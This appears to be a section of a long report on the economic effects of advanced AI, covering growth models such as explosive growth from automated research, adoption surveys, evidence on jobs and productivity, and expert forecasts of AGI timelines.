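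### A tenfold rise in income

Russell estimates that world GDP could rise about tenfold, which would be a jump of the first kind. He starts from the goal of giving everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He sets that standard, somewhat arbitrarily, at being better off than 88% of Americans. Reaching it would raise world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

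Russell then works out what the extra income is worth today. He discounts the future at 5% a year, so $105 next year counts the same as $100 now. At that rate $1 a year for ever is worth $20, because $20 in an account paying 5% earns $1 a year. The extra income is therefore worth

(750 − 76) / 0.05 ≈ 13,500

trillion dollars, or $13.5 quadrillion, if all of it arrives at once. If it arrives gradually over ten years, the value is $9.4 quadrillion, and over 20 years it is $6.8 quadrillion.

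These totals depend heavily on the discount rate. At 2%, the same income would be worth $33.7 quadrillion. The calculation is also based on world GDP staying at $76 trillion for ever without AI. At 3% growth a year, it would pass $750 trillion within 80 years anyway, so most of the gain from AI would come from getting there decades sooner.

Russell's estimate assumes no revolutionary inventions, only that general-purpose AI would apply existing knowledge more widely and effectively. The last tenfold rise in income per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. American GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, or $85,000 per person. By a rough calculation, if every country used existing technology as productively as the United States does, the world's eight billion people would produce $680 trillion a year, nearly Russell's figure.

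If the rise took 20 years, the world economy would grow by about 12% a year. Growth would then slow again, because there would be no more catching up to do.

### Land, energy and late arrivals

Limited natural resources seem unlikely to prevent a tenfold rise. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they have since revised, that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and that this share is not rising much. If the share stays at 5%, ten times as much of everything except natural resources would raise output 8.9-fold. With a constant share of 20%, output would still rise 6.3-fold.

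The world uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight, so a tenfold increase would still keep use below one five-hundredth. The rare-earth metals in electronics are spread thinly through much of the Earth's crust, and with enough energy people could mine and refine them. The speed of growth is a bigger problem. Trammell and Korinek note that firms find it hard to replace energy with other things in the short run but much easier over longer periods, so a tenfold rise in energy use over ten years would strain supplies far more than the same rise over 50 years.

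Some things can't become ten times as plentiful. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) includes among them human attention and positional goods, which people value partly because few others have them. If everyone had Russell's target income, they could all afford a good kitchen, but they could not all have a house overlooking the same lake.

Unequal access is a more serious objection, because most of the gain in Russell's estimate would have to come in poor countries, where incomes are furthest below the target. Russell warns that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology. Even if nobody hoarded it, automation would probably reach poor countries late. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, explains that low wages keep people cheaper than machines for longer, while costly loans, unreliable electricity and a lack of engineers make machines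 more expensive to use.

Suppose machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years. The poor country will start automating about ten years later. In Latham-Proença's main scenario, AI eventually raises growth by 16 percentage points. A country that gets this boost ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay (e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5). If only three quarters of the tasks people now do are ever automated, it ends up with a little over a third.

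The ten-year figure is partly a judgment based on history. The internet reached the slower countries about six years after the faster ones, but countries also differ in how much they use a technology once they have it. Across 25 major technologies, average use in non-Western countries was 47% of the Western level. A country that adopts AI late in this scenario still becomes much richer, but if AI spread this unevenly, the world would take longer to reach Russell's $750 trillion than if only the technology mattered.

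### Machines that make machines

For growth to stay fast, the economy has to keep multiplying whatever produces its output. Today it can't do that with machines alone. If the building firm buys a second digger but doesn't hire a second driver, one digger stands idle. A machine that could do every task, including building and repairing other machines, would remove this limit. Output would then be

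Y = A × K

where K is capital, meaning the value of all machines, buildings and computers, and A is what each dollar of capital produces in a year. People save a share s of output and turn it into new capital, while a share δ of the old capital wears out. The economy therefore grows at the rate

growth = s × A − δ

With A at 0.4, $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year. If people save 20% of that, they build $8 of new machines. If 5% of the old ones wear out, they lose $5, so the stock grows by 3%, to $103. If they save 50%, they build $20 of new machines and growth is 15%.

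Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth. The 18% growth rate in Latham-Proença's scenario comes from a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which A is 0.5, machines wear out at 10% a year and people save 56% of output. If people saved 25%, the same economy would grow by only 2.5% a year.

They might well save more than that, because each $100 invested would earn $40 a year after wear and tear. But Trammell and Korinek note that higher returns can lead people to save less, since they expect to be rich later. How much people save also depends largely on who owns the machines. Owners of capital now save more of their income than wage earners do, which would favour growth, but some economists model a future in which retired people own most of the capital and spend what it earns.

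A is just as uncertain. Latham-Proença has no credible estimate of it for an economy whose capital includes the robots, mines, factories and power systems needed to build more of all of these.

The transition could also run short of money. Workers' savings pay for some of today's investment, so automation that lowered wages quickly might reduce its own funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI workers are enough to pay for further automation. In the example with A at 0.4, the owners have to save 12.5% of output just to replace what wears out.

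Growth keeps accelerating if the machines also improve. If A rises by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years. With saving at 50%, the stock of machines would by then be growing by 35% a year instead of 15%. Restrepo's finding that growth follows compute is consistent with this, since computers are among the machines the economy would be multiplying.

Fixed resources would stop this acceleration but might leave growth very fast. If 5% of income goes to natural resources and the rest to machines, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives long-run growth of 20 times the rate at which technology improves. When a third of income goes to machines, as it does now, growth is 1.5 times that rate. So technology that improved by 1% a year would eventually produce growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

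This loop requires machines to do only the work that goes into making more machines, such as mining, chip-making and assembly. People might still cut hair and teach. If a third of the income from such services went to machines, and machines could replace people there about as easily as the standard formula assumes, 15% annual growth in machines would raise the output of those services by 5% a year. Services in which machines could not replace people would hold back consumption. In 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported little sign in the supply chains for robots and computers that such a loop had begun.

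### Machines that do research

Machines could also improve technology instead of just multiplying. Economists often describe research with a formula like

dQ/dt = R^λ × Q^φ

Here Q is the level of technology (in Restrepo's formula it is compute), dQ/dt is how fast technology improves, and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries provide better tools and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

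As long as people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the population. If machines do it, better technology makes the economy richer, and the economy can buy more machines to do more research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises the amount of research by m%. Then R rises as Q^m, and the formula becomes

dQ/dt = Q^(λm + φ)

The outcome depends on whether the exponent is above or below 1. The table assumes that technology takes ten years to double the first time.

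| λm + φ | Years for each of the first four doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 14, 20, 28 | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.5 | 10, 7, 5, 3.5 | Infinitely many doublings within 34 years |

Mathematicians say the last case "explodes". In practice, technology would improve faster and faster until something the formula leaves out, such as energy, ran short. That might happen after two doublings or after ten. Economists also use "explosive growth" more loosely for growth about ten times as fast as today's.

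Something similar may have happened before. The economist Michael Kremer, whose theory of weak links appeared in the previous section, also modelled population growth over the past million years. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so the population grew faster. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began having fewer children.

To find out whether machine researchers would restart it, one can rewrite the condition λm + φ > 1 as

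m × λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for λ/(1 − φ) in the whole economy, so m has to be above 3. If machines do all the research, m is 1/(1 − α), where α is machines' share of the income from producing goods and services.

| Machines' share of income from production (α) | m | m × 1/3 | Does growth explode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 67% | 3 | 1 | Borderline |
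| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | Yes |

Automating research would therefore not be enough if production stayed as automated as it is now. As machines do more of the work of production, each discovery adds more to output, and the economy can fund more research.

Software could be an exception. The computing needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year, while the number of people researching AI has grown a little more slowly. Trammell and Korinek infer that λ/(1 − φ) is above 1 for software, and cite data that imply about 5 for computer chips. If AI systems that do research needed half as much computing, the same chips could run twice as many of them, so m would be 1 and software could improve explosively without any new chips. These estimates of λ/(1 − φ) may be too high, because they attribute all of an industry's progress to research in that industry, including any progress that came from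 discoveries elsewhere.

### Why the models disagree

Well-known models combine these loops in different ways. Trammell and Korinek review an influential 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in each sector also helps the others. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation tool whose users choose the assumptions.

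| Model | What machines do | What holds growth back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | A growing share of production and research | Diminishing returns to machines and ideas | Growth can explode before machines do every task |
| Trammell and Korinek | Production, research or both | Natural resources, the need for experiments, falling profits from inventions | Automating production raises growth in nearly every case, but automating research alone may not |
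| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of research elsewhere | Diminishing returns to ideas | Growth explodes within six years |
| *GATE* | More tasks as computing power grows | The cost of building quickly, limits on chips and software, and optionally land | Depends on the user's settings |

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which kind of research machines take over. If machines do only research, an estimate of 1/3 for the whole economy leads to slow growth. Davidson and colleagues instead fit their simulation to the much faster progress of AI. They find that better software helps other fields of research and that the extra output pays for more research, with each effect reinforcing the other. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

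*GATE* focuses on how AI gets built. Its users choose how much training computation it would take for automation to start taking off, and how much it would take to train a system that could do every task. Between those two amounts, every tenfold increase in computation automates the same additional share of tasks. If the range ran from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ operations, each tenfold increase would automate a tenth of the work that wasn't yet automated at the start of the range. Building chip factories faster costs disproportionately more, so the economy can't put everything into computing at once. An optional setting makes investors unsure whether automation will ever be complete, which leads them to invest later.

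*GATE* allows research to improve chips and AI software but leaves out all other technological progress, such as new medicines or better batteries. Epoch AI says this may make the results too cautious. Including such progress would often make growth approach infinity, which *GATE* could not easily handle. On the other hand, *GATE* assumes that AI developers never run short of training data, so it may project automation too early.

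In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth stays slow for decades because people still do some essential tasks. The models in the table differ from theirs mainly in how soon machines take over those tasks. None of the models can predict that date from economic theory. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, and the most modest of three scenarios adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Anton Korinek also co-wrote the paper with a growth explosion in six years. The two papers are compatible because they start from different amounts of automation.

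### Experiments, profits and permits

Ideas seem to be getting harder to find, and the estimate of 1/3 already reflects this. That estimate implies that automating research alone would make little difference in the very long run. If the population grew by 1% a year, growth in technology would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

But there could be a large surge first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and if it kept doing so, it would reach 640 million after five years. A temporary surge of that size might be enough to invent robots that could do the rest of production, and growth would then no longer depend on research alone.

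Waiting for experiments is a harder problem. A million virtual engineers might design a new kind of damp-proof wall in an afternoon, but they would need ten years to confirm that it stays dry that long. If discoveries have to come one after another, research has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. Research may also depend on information that only ordinary economic activity produces, such as how thousands of these walls perform in use.

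One large AI system might get around some of this by considering more ideas together than any team of people can, and better computers could replace some experiments with simulations, but neither would remove the wait altogether. This is a strong objection to explosive growth driven by research, at least outside software. It is a much weaker objection to explosive growth driven by machines that make machines, because building another copy of a working robot requires no discovery.

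Faster invention could also discourage inventors. A company that develops a better product earns extra profits only until someone else improves on it. If the next improvement comes after a month instead of ten years, the first company may never recover its costs. In one version of the 2019 model, automating part of research slows growth for this reason. The effect should be smaller if AI makes research cheaper, since an invention that costs a tenth as much can pay for itself in a tenth of the time. Governments can also pay for research that earns no profit.

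Limits on energy would probably stop explosive growth eventually, but not keep it from starting. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, at 15% a year, it would rise 5,000-fold in 61 years and equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. Greater efficiency would postpone that date. The more immediate difficulty is that new power stations and grid connections take years to build.

Laws could slow growth at any of these stages. Even if a robot can build an extension in a week, work can't start for three months if the town takes that long to issue the permit. Latham-Proença allows 15 years for the whole transition, with a few years for changes in AI research and software and roughly another decade for construction, factories, regulation and the reorganisation of firms.

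Governments would have a strong reason to relax such rules. After 20 years, a country growing by 15% a year would be nine times as rich as one that started equally rich and grew by 3%. But a government may accept slower growth to protect jobs or safety, especially if other countries agree to do the same. A limit on one essential step, such as building power stations, is enough to slow growth across the whole economy.

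### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

The software loop could start soonest, because AI can already do some of the work of improving AI. Trammell and Korinek wrote in 2025 that AI was starting to contribute to research. They cite evidence that the share of AI research attributable to capital, such as computers, is growing at an accelerating rate. They also cite Eloundou and colleagues' comparison of 11 job groups, in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. But exposure only measures which tasks a model might affect, not how much faster the work gets done.

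Even a large contribution from AI may not speed up research much. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

In 2025, Trammell and Korinek found that economic growth was not rising, but they point out that this doesn't rule out an explosion in growth. If AI transforms research first and production only later, economic statistics would show little sign of an explosion beforehand.

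AI could be helping researchers even if progress in AI stays steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without that help. For growth to become explosive, AI's contribution would have to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Latham-Proença treats this as an informed personal forecast and doesn't use it in the calculations.

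Another way to estimate the timing is to look at how much data AI needs. Trammell and Korinek suppose that AI needs about 10,000 times as much data as a person to learn a comparable skill. The data needed for a given ability has roughly halved each year, and at that pace the gap would close in about 13 years. It would close sooner if AI sped up the research.

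## How fast AI is being adopted, and its measured effects so far

AI adds to output only when firms use it, however fast it improves. Earlier inventions of similar reach took decades to make countries noticeably richer. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called such inventions general-purpose technologies. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), think AI has the three characteristics of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

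A general-purpose technology differs from general-purpose AI in that it doesn't have to do any task by itself. Electricity, the standard example, needs a device such as a motor or a lamp to be useful.

### Why electricity took decades

Public power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, when factories still ran on steam. One large engine turned the belts, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, though this often required a new building. In testimony to the US Senate that cited the economic historian Paul David, Rinehart (2026) puts the turning point after 1914–17, when looser regulation let manufacturers experiment with new methods.

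Computers were also slow to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity began to accelerate around mid-1996, according to Fortune (2026), and the full benefits of the internet took several more years to appear.

Official statistics make the delay look worse than it is. Suppose the six people in the building firm spend a tenth of their hours for a year setting up an AI system and rewriting their procedures. The firm's income falls from $1 million to $900,000 for the same total hours, so its measured productivity drops by 10%. Statisticians count the hours spent on the better procedures but not the procedures themselves. If income later rises to $1.2 million, they record a 33% jump from the bad year, although the firm is only 20% more productive than when it started. Erik Brynjolfsson,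 Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs.

In Feng's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Harvard economist and former White House adviser Jason Furman says some American firms have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use AI. He says most firms have not used it on any scale, while perhaps 10% have found uses that make them much more productive.

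### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate the invention of new methods from the making of useful products and from their adoption, each of which has its own pace. Slides by Narayanan add a last stage, adaptation, in which people change how they work. For the building firm, a model that reads drawings more accurately is an invention, and an estimating program that uses it is a product. Adoption happens when the owner buys the program. In the adaptation stage, the firm might start offering clients a fixed price on the day they call.

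The early stages can take months, but the later ones depend on habits, contracts and rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large economic effects "on the timescale of decades", in a passage quoted in *Lab vs. Life*. They also distrust exam scores as a guide, since a model can pass a test without being part of a useful product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that even if AI could improve itself, its benefits and harms would arrive when people deployed it, and many limits on what it could do would lie outside the AI itself.

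*AI as Normal Technology* excludes "superintelligent" AI from its prediction that people will spend more and more of their time controlling AI, as the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out. The paper's reason is that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Russell's definition is harder to dismiss on those grounds because its standard is human ability.

An AI system that could learn any human task might require much less reorganisation than electricity did. Firms are already organised around workers who read manuals, ask colleagues and learn from corrections. A machine that could do the same would fit into a building firm much as a new estimator does, without the firm having to reorganise.

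The history of the electric motor suggests a limit to this reply. The first motors also fitted straight into existing factories, and for that reason they changed little. A machine that takes over a job saves the wage immediately, which is much more than a factory saved by switching to a cheaper engine. But a firm would still have to change how it works to use the advantages that people lack, such as running a thousand copies overnight. The reply is therefore a better argument for quick early savings in office work than for a quick transformation of the whole economy.

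Current evidence can't settle the matter, because today's systems still struggle to learn on the job. Slow adoption of a chatbot that has to be told the firm's prices again every day is consistent with both views.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Surveys of AI use give figures from under 20% to nearly 90%, mostly because they cover different groups and use different questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers businesses. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives the latest results from the polling company Gallup's survey of employees. The GenAI Adoption Tracker also surveys workers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey of people in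 organisations around the world.

| Survey | Date | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, businesses | December 2025 to May 2026 | The business used AI in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| Gallup, employees | Third quarter of 2026 | Used AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, employees | Third quarter of 2026 | Used AI at work daily | 16% |
| GenAI Adoption Tracker, workers aged 18 to 64 | May 2026 | Used generative AI for their job | 45.2% |
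| McKinsey, people in organisations | Published August 2026 | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| McKinsey, people in organisations | Published August 2026 | AI contributed anything to operating profit | 37% |

Fortune reported in December that the Census figure had reached about a quarter.

Counting firms gives a lower figure than counting workers, because most firms are small and large ones use AI more. In a town with one company of 500 people and nine firms of six, if only the big company uses AI, then 10% of businesses use it, but 90% of workers have an employer that does. Surveys that ask about a shorter period also give lower figures. An office manager who asks a chatbot for help with a letter every two months is a user by Gallup's definition, but the Census Bureau would miss that use in most of its two-week periods.

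Survey wording also affects measured adoption. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In test interviews, some firms that answered no were using it for hiring or accounting, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* by Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses and publishes its own adoption figures. The Bureau now asks about "any of its business functions", so the new figures aren't comparable with the old. The new wording doesn't explain all of the growth, though. Using only answers to the old question, Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024.

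Gallup's figures suggest that the share of employees using AI at work is growing more slowly, while more employers are introducing AI tools. The share who use AI at all rose from 46% at the end of 2025 to 50% in the first quarter of 2026 (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026) and 52% in the second. In the second quarter, 47% of employees said their organisation had introduced AI tools, up from 41% three months earlier (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 2026).

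Time spent using AI is probably the best measure of its adoption at work. By the tracker's estimate, people used generative AI in 6.3% of all working hours in May 2026, and it saved them 2.2% of their hours. Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think. They seem to be doing parts of their old jobs faster without reorganizing the work around AI.

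In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, though few people can measure their own productivity. Yet the share who saw any effect on operating profit was about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% worked in organisations where AI accounted for at least 5% of operating profit and had a "significant" impact. Those organisations were more likely to redesign their work around AI. The J-curve would predict this, but well-run companies may simply be better at both making money and redesigning work.

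### Licences, liability and law

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators there determine how quickly AI is adopted. How much a licensing rule slows automation depends on what the licensed person has to do. Suppose wiring a house takes 40 hours and inspecting the wiring takes two. If the law requires a licensed electrician to do the wiring, a robot can't replace any of that work, even if it is capable of it. If the law requires only that an electrician inspect the wiring and sign off on it, robots can do the wiring and one electrician can cover 20 times as many houses.

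Liability slows the adoption of AI even where the law allows AI to do the work. If an engineer miscalculates a beam, the client knows whom to sue, and the engineer has insurance. Bengio and colleagues note that legal responsibility for many harms from AI remains unclear. Insurers may also find AI harder to cover than people, since a flaw shared by every copy of an estimating program could produce claims from thousands of builders at once.

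Software development has few such obstacles, and firms there have moved quickly. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations already used coding agents on a large scale, and 32% said theirs had decided against buying some software because they could now build it themselves. But law can't be the main reason most other firms have been slow. Nobody needs a licence to draft a quotation or chase an invoice, yet in an American survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI use was 18% in the information industry and only 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

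Governments can also remove these obstacles, as they did for electricity. Whether they will depends partly on what happens to jobs.

### Effects on jobs

Bengio and colleagues report that AI usually raises people's productivity on particular tasks by 20% to 60% in controlled experiments, and by 15% to 30% in most experiments at real workplaces. Researchers decide who gets to use AI in these experiments, so they can show that it caused the improvement. The experiments can't show the effect on employment, which depends on whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper, as they did with cloth.

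Freelance markets react fastest because clients hire for one job at a time. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. A company with permanent staff would respond more slowly and might retrain its writers instead of laying them off.

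Payroll records show how many people firms employ each month and how old they are. Researchers combine these records with estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could affect. American studies find that since ChatGPT's release, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen for early-career workers but held steady or risen for older ones. A British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions.

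The difference between age groups makes a collapse in demand for software a less likely explanation, because that should have hurt older programmers too. But overhiring during the pandemic could also produce this difference, since a firm with too many staff would stop recruiting before it dismissed experienced people. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that overhiring is the real reason for many technology companies' cuts and that AI is an excuse. Payroll records alone can't rule this out, because they show who was in an exposed occupation but not who used AI.

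Researchers in Denmark asked workers whether they used AI and linked the answers to official employment records. They found no discernible connection between AI adoption and overall employment, and a national study in the United States found none for exposure to AI. This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about young people, because an average over all workers can hide job losses in a small group. The Danish survey covered workers, so it also left out graduates whom nobody had hired.

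The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Bengio and colleagues call the early evidence mixed, with little effect on total employment but concentrated effects on certain jobs and on junior workers. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, also find small and somewhat mixed effects, and think most of the transition is still to come.

Junior workers would plausibly be affected first if AI automates the routine tasks they do. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, automating the easier tasks in a job tends to raise its pay but reduce the number of people doing it, while automating the expert tasks does the opposite. If AI writes the routine estimates that trainees used to write, a firm needs fewer trainees, and the remaining estimators do harder work for higher pay. The firm may then be short of experienced estimators in ten years.

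Managers have so far expected more job cuts than they have made. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting a reduction has since risen to 39%.

### Effects on national productivity

*Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) reports that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004. It has since grown faster. In a post about the paper for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, Syverson calculates that a lasting rise in this growth rate from 1.5% to 2.2% would make GDP per person 7% higher after ten years.

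Brynjolfsson believes AI is already responsible for part of the acceleration in productivity growth. In Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, he points out that this growth doubled in 2025 and argues that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Carollo and colleagues disagree because most of the improvement began before generative AI had spread. Syverson accepts that the timing is awkward for Brynjolfsson's view, but thinks AI may be contributing by now even if something else started the acceleration.

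The acceleration in productivity may partly reflect firms making fuller use of the people and machines they already have, as they do when business is good. A bricklayer who used to wait two days a week for materials lays more bricks per paid hour once deliveries pick up, without any new technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustments for hours worked and for how fully firms use their capacity. Mihov also finds that the growth of 2024 and 2025 came without any gain in total factor productivity, which then fell in 2026.

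Official figures can also understate AI's benefits. GDP largely leaves out free services such as search engines and chatbots, according to RAND, an American research institute, and statisticians struggle to value improvements in quality. If a free chatbot helps a homeowner plan an extension, GDP may not change.

Furman estimates that output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and that AI has contributed about half a percentage point in total over that time. At the old rate of 1.5% a year, output per hour would have grown about four percentage points less over those six and a half years, so AI would account for roughly an eighth of the extra growth.

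That is less than workers' own reports suggest. If AI made people 15% to 30% more productive during the 6.3% of hours in which they use it, total output would rise by 0.9% to 1.9%, close to the 2.2% of hours they say they save. Workers may spend some of that saved time checking the AI's output or taking longer breaks. Because they use AI for a small share of their hours, it can help greatly with particular tasks and still be hard to detect in national statistics.

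*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom in data centres has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three quarters of that extra investment went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP, so the investment itself raised GDP by about 0.3%. People also spent more because rising share prices made them richer, which brought the total increase to about 0.6%.

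These gains come from demand, as people and firms buy more. In Furman's simulation, GDP would have risen just as much if the new data centres had stood empty. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains, which let the economy supply more with the same workers, "debatable and not large". Strong growth during an investment boom is therefore poor evidence that AI has made workers more productive. Furman's model predicts that if the boom ended and share prices fell back, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

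### What forecasters expect

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known cautious forecast in 2024. It multiplies three numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

AI could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by their economic value. Firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those tasks within ten years, a figure taken from a study of computer vision. Where firms used it, AI would cut costs by 14.4%, based on experiments with early chatbots. Multiplying these three figures gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade.

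The result is sensitive to the inputs, since doubling all three numbers would multiply the gain by eight. In a reply the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method but read the evidence on each number differently. They estimated between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68, which is slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate of the total gain over ten years.

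Acemoglu's assumptions about what AI can do are now out of date. They describe chatbots that answered questions, whereas current agents can often finish software tasks that take a person days. National statistics have not yet disproved his forecast, but Furman's figure of half a percentage point suggests that the gains from AI may pass Acemoglu's total well before 2034. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Furman's figure measures output per hour. Neither calculation allows for AI that makes discoveries. The New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics (2026) finds that whether forecasts include such discoveries largely explains why some predict gains of a few per cent of GDP over a decade and others predict much more.

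Furman forecasts that growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. His forecast is for AI that keeps making workers more productive, so we can infer little from it about a system that could replace them.

The large technology companies are betting on larger effects. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection that they and others will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres and related equipment from 2025 to 2032. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that the five largest firms would risk bankruptcy unless their profits grew in line with their spending. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7 times. But investors' hopes can be wrong, as they were for the many railway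 investors who lost their money.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the April and May results of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the survey panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. The corresponding date for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

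The experts gave these dates on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, so the chance of it by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. Under the definition used, a single occupation that machines could not do would delay AGI, even if they had taken over most office work years before. The definition also doesn't consider cost, so a system that cost five times as much as a construction estimator would count as AGI, though no builder would use it to save money.

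AI has already met or nearly met some of the panel's other forecasts ahead of time. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. This happened in 2026. In spring 2026, the experts expected that by December the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

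GPT-6 Astra is probably well past that. It succeeds half the time on tasks that take about a working week. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about seven hours. The median expert expected that length to reach eight hours by 2030.

The panel's date for AGI may therefore also be too late. But experts who underestimated progress on proofs and programs, which a computer can check, have less reason to revise their forecasts for management or teaching.
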